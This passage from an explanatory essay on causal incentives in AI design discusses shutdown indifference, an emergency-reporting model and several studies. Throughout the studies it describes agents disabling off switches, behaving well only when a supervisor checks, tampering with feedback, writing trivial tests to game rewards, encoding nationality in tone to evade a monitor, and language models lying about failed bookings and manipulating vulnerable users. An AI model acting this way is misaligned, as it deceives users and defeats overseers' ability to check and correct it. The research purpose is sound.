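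The AI is also reckless about being stopped. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn 1 dollar legally or steal 2. Theft makes a shutdown 99 per cent likely, and a shutdown would lose it a further 100 dollars. The AI steals, because stealing leaves it a dollar ahead whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can at least shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. The AI could also still manage the news if it can use few resources to build a device that resists shutdown only after good news. Thornley expects that building one would take too many resources to be worthwhile in most cases, and that the devices needing the fewest would be easy to notice.

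Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the method sacrifices too much performance. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained AIs to satisfy Thornley's condition in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button that lengthens the game. These AIs take the longer game only about half the time, however many coins it would bring. Thorstad compares them to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. In response to a similar comparison, Thornley's paper argues that this reasoning is a mistake for somebody who prefers freedom to jail, but that the AI has no preference between a long run and a short one. The remaining dispute is whether designers should want an AI that doesn't care about running for longer when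 that would help people.

Thorstad also doubts that indifference is necessary, because an AI that cares about people would take a request to stop seriously, as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. That may be true, but Thornley's proposal is meant for cases in which training has failed to produce such an AI.

### No preference about a declaration

Thornley notes that similar conditions could apply wherever designers want an AI to have preferences within each situation but not between situations. In the emergency model, the AI would have preferences between two days that both have a declaration, and between two days that both lack one, but not between a day with a declaration and a day without one.

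On a quiet day, the AI scores 12 if the officer declares an emergency and 10 otherwise. Its report changes only how likely each outcome is, so the AI is indifferent between reporting alarm and reporting calm. The same is true in an attack, when it scores 9 or 2. Any positive accuracy reward then makes its reports honest. This assumes a tiny chance that the officer declares an emergency after a report of calm on a quiet day. If the AI thought this impossible, the two reports would no longer have the same set of possible outcomes, and it would choose between them at random. After a declaration, the AI still prefers wide powers to narrow ones, because it makes that choice within one situation.

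It also patches the weakness that attackers are using. With equal weights, patching scores 11.5 + 9.5 = 21 and leaving the attack alone scores $w$ + 2, where $w$ is the score for fighting with wide powers, so the AI lets the attack happen only if $w$ is above 19. The path-specific objective with calm as the default gave the same threshold, but there it depended on how often the officer would have declared an emergency anyway, while here the designers set it by choosing the weights. If they give days with a declaration only a tenth of the total weight, the threshold rises to 79.

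The AI is reckless here too. Suppose a noisy network test earns the AI 0.1 points but looks so much like an attack that the officer nearly always declares an emergency. The AI runs the test every quiet day, because it ends up 0.1 points ahead whether or not the officer declares an emergency. Each false emergency loses the designers 6 points.

### Deducting what the declaration is worth

Compensation is simpler to apply to the emergency model. Wide powers are worth 2 extra points on a quiet day and 7 in an attack, so after a declaration the designers deduct 2 points if there was no attack and 7 if there was one. They use an independent inquiry to establish whether there was an attack, and they must make the deduction whether or not the AI uses its wide powers. After a declaration, using wide powers then scores 10 on a quiet day and using narrow ones scores 8. In an attack, wide powers score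 2 and narrow ones −5, so the AI still uses its powers as intended.

| Deduction without / with an attack | Quiet day: alarm | Quiet day: calm | Attack: alarm | Attack: calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 10 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 / 7 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 / 7.5 | 10.45 | 10 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| 2.5 / 6.5 | 9.55 | 10 | 2.45 | 2.25 |

With exact deductions, both reports score the same, and any positive accuracy reward makes the AI honest. Small errors in the deductions give the AI a reason to lie again. If the designers deduct 1.5 points instead of 2, the AI gains 0.45 points by raising a false alarm. If they deduct 7.5 instead of 7, it gains 0.2 points by hiding an attack. The accuracy reward has to be larger than these gains. On the rare quiet day when wide powers are worth 7 extra points, a false alarm gains the AI 4.5 points even with a deduction of 2.

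Errors in the other direction help. If the designers deduct too much after false emergencies and too little after real ones, the AI does best by telling the truth, even without an accuracy reward. Random mistakes by the inquiry have the same effect. If it is wrong one time in ten, the average deduction is 2.5 on quiet days and 6.5 in attacks. Designers who are unsure of the exact figures should therefore err in this direction rather than aim for indifference. For example, deducting 8 on quiet days and 6 in attacks would keep the AI's reports honest even on the rare quiet day.

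Exact compensation also gives the AI a new reason to interfere with the inquiry, because it loses 5 points more when the inquiry finds an attack. If the AI can erase all traces of an attack, it can do so and report calm, which earns an expected 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5 points plus the accuracy reward. An honest alarm earns 2 points plus the same reward, so a larger accuracy reward doesn't remove the incentive to erase the traces. Deductions of 8 and 6 do remove it, although on the rare quiet day the AI would gain 0.9 points by sounding the alarm and planting evidence of an attack.

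The AI still prevents attacks. Patching the weakness scores 9.5, while allowing the attack scores 2, or 3.8 if the designers carelessly set $w$ to 11. With a deduction of 7, the AI allows the attack only if $w$ is above about 17.3. But it patches too readily, as it did when its score fixed the declaration at "not declared". It makes the same mistake with a patch that takes 4 points off the score.

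The designers could make the deduction adjust, as $\theta$ does, to always equal what wide powers are worth that day. This would deal with the rare quiet day, but the AI would neglect to prepare for emergencies. Suppose a daily rehearsal takes 0.1 points off its score and makes wide powers worth 3 points more in an attack. With a fixed deduction, the AI rehearses because the rehearsal adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27 points a day, more than the 0.1 it loses. With an adjustable deduction, it doesn't rehearse because the deduction rises by the same 3 points, leaving only the 0.1-point loss.

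A break in the line that carries the AI's reports to the officer poses a similar problem to a broken stop button. An AI that earns its accuracy reward for *sending* a correct report has no reason to repair the line. The designers can give it a reason by rewarding only correct reports that reach the officer.

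## Trained agents: whether learning produces the incentives the diagram predicts

Causal incentive analysis assumes that an AI does whatever raises its score. Real AIs are trained, and training may miss the best policy or optimise something other than the score the designers intended. Trained agents usually do what the diagram predicts, but some learning algorithms ignore an incentive in the environment, and no agent can learn a way to raise its score that it never tries.

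### An overseer who overrides the agent

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four learning algorithms in settings where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, for instance because an overseer steps in. All four are forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what earns reward. One of them, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action as

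$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This formula assumes that the agent will take the best next action, even if an overseer would block it. Two versions of an algorithm called Sarsa replace the best next action with a particular one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's policy picks, and empirical Sarsa uses the action that really happens. Evolution strategies, the fourth algorithm, ignores single actions. It tries out whole policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward.

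In one test, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. The reward also has a flaw, and exploiting it earns 1 point in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the version of the task it didn't choose.

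| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs. The averages follow from the rewards; an agent that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would get 1.8. The result of the simulation is a trigger variable because it determines whether the agent may act in the real task. Evolution strategies learned to control it by behaving well only in the simulation. The algorithm found this policy by comparing only total rewards, without planning or modelling a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards,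 because the supervisor can see what they are trying to do.

The algorithms split the same way in a test with an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. In another test, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because an algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

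Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, if they explore enough, converge on the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent. The diagram of that imaginary environment contains no incentive to avoid overrides. An analyst therefore has to draw the problem that the algorithm solves, which may differ from the one the agent is in. This result doesn't help the designers in the emergency model, though, because the officer's declaration changes the reward for the AI's actions rather than overriding them. Q-learning, like any other algorithm, would learn to sound the alarm for the extra reward.

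### Approval for an action that the agent didn't take

An agent that can tamper with its feedback poses a further problem for training. If tampering raises the feedback, the agent only ever sees inflated feedback about tampering. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose that the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor says how good that other action would be in the long run, and training uses only this answer. (Counterfactual oracles rest on a similar separation between the answers that people read and the answers that earn reward.)

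Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(k)$ the supervisor's honest approval, and $c$ the amount by which the action taken inflates the feedback. A standard training method, policy gradients, adjusts the policy $\pi$ on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

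The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and so can't all rise together. Tampering therefore leaves the average adjustment the same as with honest feedback. The two terms separate only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

Uesato and colleagues tested whether learning produces the predicted incentives in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by moving a block.

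| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
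| Agent trained on rewards it can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupling brought policy gradients down to that level. But most of the improvement came from another change, training the agent on approval of single actions instead of on rewards that accumulate over time. The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

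The method relies on accurate approval, which in this experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards. It also assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every action equally. Suppose an overseer in the emergency model gives 1 point for a report of calm and 0 for an alarm on a quiet day, but adds 2 points to any mark after hearing an alarm actually sounded. An AI marked on the report it sends gets 2 points for the alarm and 1 for calm, so it learns to sound the alarm. With decoupled approval, the extra 2 points are added equally to the marks for both reports, so calm still scores 1 point more than the alarm.

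Now suppose the overseer believes whatever the AI reports. If the AI sounds the alarm with probability $p$, asking about an alarm earns $p$ points on average and asking about calm earns $1 - p$. Training then pushes the AI further towards whichever report it already makes more often. Uesato and colleagues call an action that raises its own approval "self-aggrandizing", and their proof doesn't cover such actions. They suspect the method may still work if the agent seldom tries them.

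### Training one step at a time

The one-step training in *MONA* still uses approval of single actions instead of reward from later steps, but without the decoupling. Google DeepMind researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the two tasks that used language models, both methods received the same feedback.

In the coding task, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests, but nobody checks whether they are thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the reward it was trained on, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

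In the loan task, a model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The ordinary agent scored above this limit by describing the finances of English applicants in a more doubtful tone than those of Welsh applicants, and later rejecting the applications it had described doubtfully. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

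The third task is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original researchers' released data. After ordinary training, the agent used this trick 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also stopped an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so it can remove the trick as well as keep agents from discovering it.

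An agent trained by approval is unlikely to learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see its value. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained this way can still cheat within a single step, for instance by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The researchers thought that developers in 2025 didn't need to accept these drawbacks yet, and recommended better monitoring first.

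The overseer must also judge a step without seeing its results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, this time to the copy.

In the grid task, the overseer's approval came from a perfect calculation. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers that had to learn to tell good behaviour from the trick. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions once. Because the agent failed at nearly everything, it had little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer is safe.

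### Scoring the report by approval alone

One-step training suits the emergency model because false alarms benefit the AI only through what happens later. Suppose an overseer reads each report before the officer acts and gives the AI 1 point if the report seems true. If the overseer is right with probability $p$, an honest report scores $p$ on average and a false one scores $1 - p$, so honesty scores higher whenever $p$ is above one half.

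The value of wide powers doesn't appear in this comparison, so any positive accuracy reward is enough, even on the rare quiet day when wide powers are worth 7 extra points. When the later score did flow back, a reward based on an inquiry that was right nine times in ten had to exceed about 7.9 points on that kind of day and 2.25 on other days.

The overseer must be right more than half the time on quiet days and during attacks separately. An overseer who assumed that every day was quiet would be right nine days in ten, but would mark down every true alarm, so the AI would learn to report calm during attacks. The rule also assumes that true and false reports are equally easy to judge. If they aren't, the overseer must approve true reports more often than false ones. If a frightening false alarm convinces the overseer 95 per cent of the time and a true report of calm only 90 per cent, the AI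 learns to raise false alarms.

After a declaration, the AI still uses wide powers because they earn more at the same step. Patching a weakness, however, loses the AI 0.5 points now and brings its benefit later, so an AI trained one step at a time would patch only if the overseer rewarded it. A patch raises the day's value to the designers from 8.3 points to 10, before subtracting those 0.5 points. If the overseer rewards a useful patch with the 1.7-point difference, the AI gains 1.2 points overall and patches. It does so even if the designers have carelessly set the score for fighting an attack at 11, because that score arrives at a later step. If patching loses it 4 points, as in the hospital example, the AI leaves the weakness alone and warns the officer, which is what the designers want. Path-specific objectives and exact compensation both got this case wrong.

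However, the overseer must be able to recognise a useful patch. If the overseer approves more than about 29 per cent of needless patches (0.5 divided by 1.7), the AI gains by patching on quiet days too. Waiting until the end of the day and passing on the day's score wouldn't solve this, because the AI would again gain more from a false alarm than from telling the truth.

### Language models that learn to influence their users

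Developers can also train language models on user ratings. A path then runs from the model's answer through the user's beliefs and feelings to the rating, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to see whether it would learn to exploit this path.

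In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the model admits the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users ask for support with a habit such as drug use. Some of them reward encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

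The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it appeared even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise these users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent, and kept giving everyone else good advice.

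Adding ordinary safety examples to the training reduced the harm only a little. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the trained model to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Other language models played the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such answers. It does show that a model can learn through training to find the few who do. The booking task also closely resembles the emergency model, because the trained agent misreports a condition that determines its score. But a successful booking doesn't give the agent wider powers.

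*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes a system in which reported success could do that. A personal assistant starts with permission only to read files and mail. It may send messages once its reputation score reaches 0.7, and run code or use paid services once the score reaches 0.8, if it also meets some other conditions. The score depends mainly on verified results, but the assistant's own claims count a little. Reputation is therefore a trigger variable that the assistant can influence, both by working well and by exaggerating.

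The paper didn't measure whether an AI learns to exaggerate for this purpose. Its main study is a simulation, in which the full system raised the value of completed work per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the share of success claims that were false from 33.3 to 11.5 per cent. But the author set the rate of attempted false claims with a formula that depends on how closely someone checks the claims, not on what a claim earns. So when the simulated assistant received a bonus for every claimed success, with no checks, the share of false claims stayed at 33.3 per cent. A real AI in that position would have a control incentive on the record of its success.

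The paper also reports tests of two real language models on 60 tasks. Motivating language in the prompt had no detectable effect, while giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent. This shows that resources are useful to an AI, but not whether a model would misreport its work to get them.

### Whether a trained AI pursues its score

Some researchers doubt that a trained AI pursues its training objective. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that agents trained to maximise a reward often don't seek that reward after deployment, especially when conditions differ from those in training. Levine cites Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and experiments in which agents learned some other goal that correlated with the reward during training.

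A weaker form of the incentive analysis can withstand this objection. Uesato and colleagues distinguish the policy that training would eventually reach from the direction in which each update pushes the policy. In the booking task, lies earned good ratings, so each round of training made the language model more likely to lie, even if it didn't want a thumbs up. Read this way, a control incentive is a forecast of what training will reinforce and implies nothing about what the AI wants.

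Even this forecast depends on details that the diagram leaves out. Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of decoupled Q-learning on the same feedback, and the score in the diagram was the same for both. The version without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action tampered in 19 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent for the other.

What an agent learns also depends on what it tries during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies models that must decide when to give up a familiar action because it has stopped working. Training on outcomes moved the models towards the best policy, making them switch more where switching helped and less where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in a model's initial training data, the model failed to discover it in later training and switched even less. Something similar happened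 in the loan experiment when the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that the model earned reward for discussing nationality. The model still left nationality out of its summaries, probably because it had hardly ever mentioned it before training.

An AI that never raised a false alarm would therefore never learn that false alarms are rewarded. The designers of the emergency model can't count on the AI never raising one. If it misreads one quiet day in a thousand and sounds the alarm, the mistake is rewarded, and training makes it more common. The model in the booking task also started out mostly honest, but random variation in its answers produced enough lies for training to reinforce them.

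Whether the AI has learned a habit or an aim matters most once conditions change. If the designers announce that wide powers will no longer earn anything extra, an AI that sounds alarms out of habit will go on sounding them until someone retrains it. One that sounds them to get a higher score will stop at once, but while wide powers still earn extra, it will also find new ways to get an emergency declared, such as leaving a real attack alone. Ward and colleagues' test for intention distinguishes the two by checking whether the behaviour continues when the outcome no longer depends on it.

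The evidence on present models is mixed. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in a private scratchpad, and some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation. More often, the models produced strained justifications for whatever training had rewarded, which suggests habit more than planning. *MONA* acknowledges that its method removes the training incentive for multi-step tricks but that a model might still carry one out for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

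### What a capable agent must know about causes

A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine presents, suggests that agents able to cope with change can't rely on habit alone. It concerns an agent that acts in one environment and in many altered versions of it, where someone has fixed or changed a variable or hidden part of what the agent sees. The agent knows which change is in force. If its expected score is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, an observer can infer from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. For small $\delta$, the model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the observer can infer the causal graph and all the probabilities exactly. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams that meet some technical conditions.

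The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, an AI in the officer's place with the designers' values should declare an emergency when it thinks the probability of an attack is above 6/13, or odds of 6:7. Suppose testers show it a warning light and vary how often attacks happen, and it starts to act on the light once attacks come on one day in ten. At that point the odds of an attack are 1:9 before the AI sees the light and must be 6:7 afterwards. The AI is therefore acting as if the light were 54/7, or about 7.7, times as likely to come on in an attack as on a quiet day. Enough tests of this kind recover the whole model.

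The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it can't show whether a trained AI pursues its score. Levine points out that many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour. The theorem also doesn't show whether the AI stores the model in any recognisable form.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change any other variable that determines its score, so it doesn't apply when the decision affects the score through a trigger variable. The AI in the officer's place satisfies this assumption, because declaring an emergency doesn't cause an attack, but the AI that reports to the officer violates it, because its report changes the declaration.

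A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel does cover actions that change the world. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions, and the model must be more accurate if the agent can achieve goals with more steps. The theorem doesn't apply to the AI that sounds the alarm every day, which follows one rule and doesn't need to know anything about the officer. An AI that could bring about any outcome someone asked for, with either a sceptical or a trusting officer, would have to know how each officer responds to its reports.
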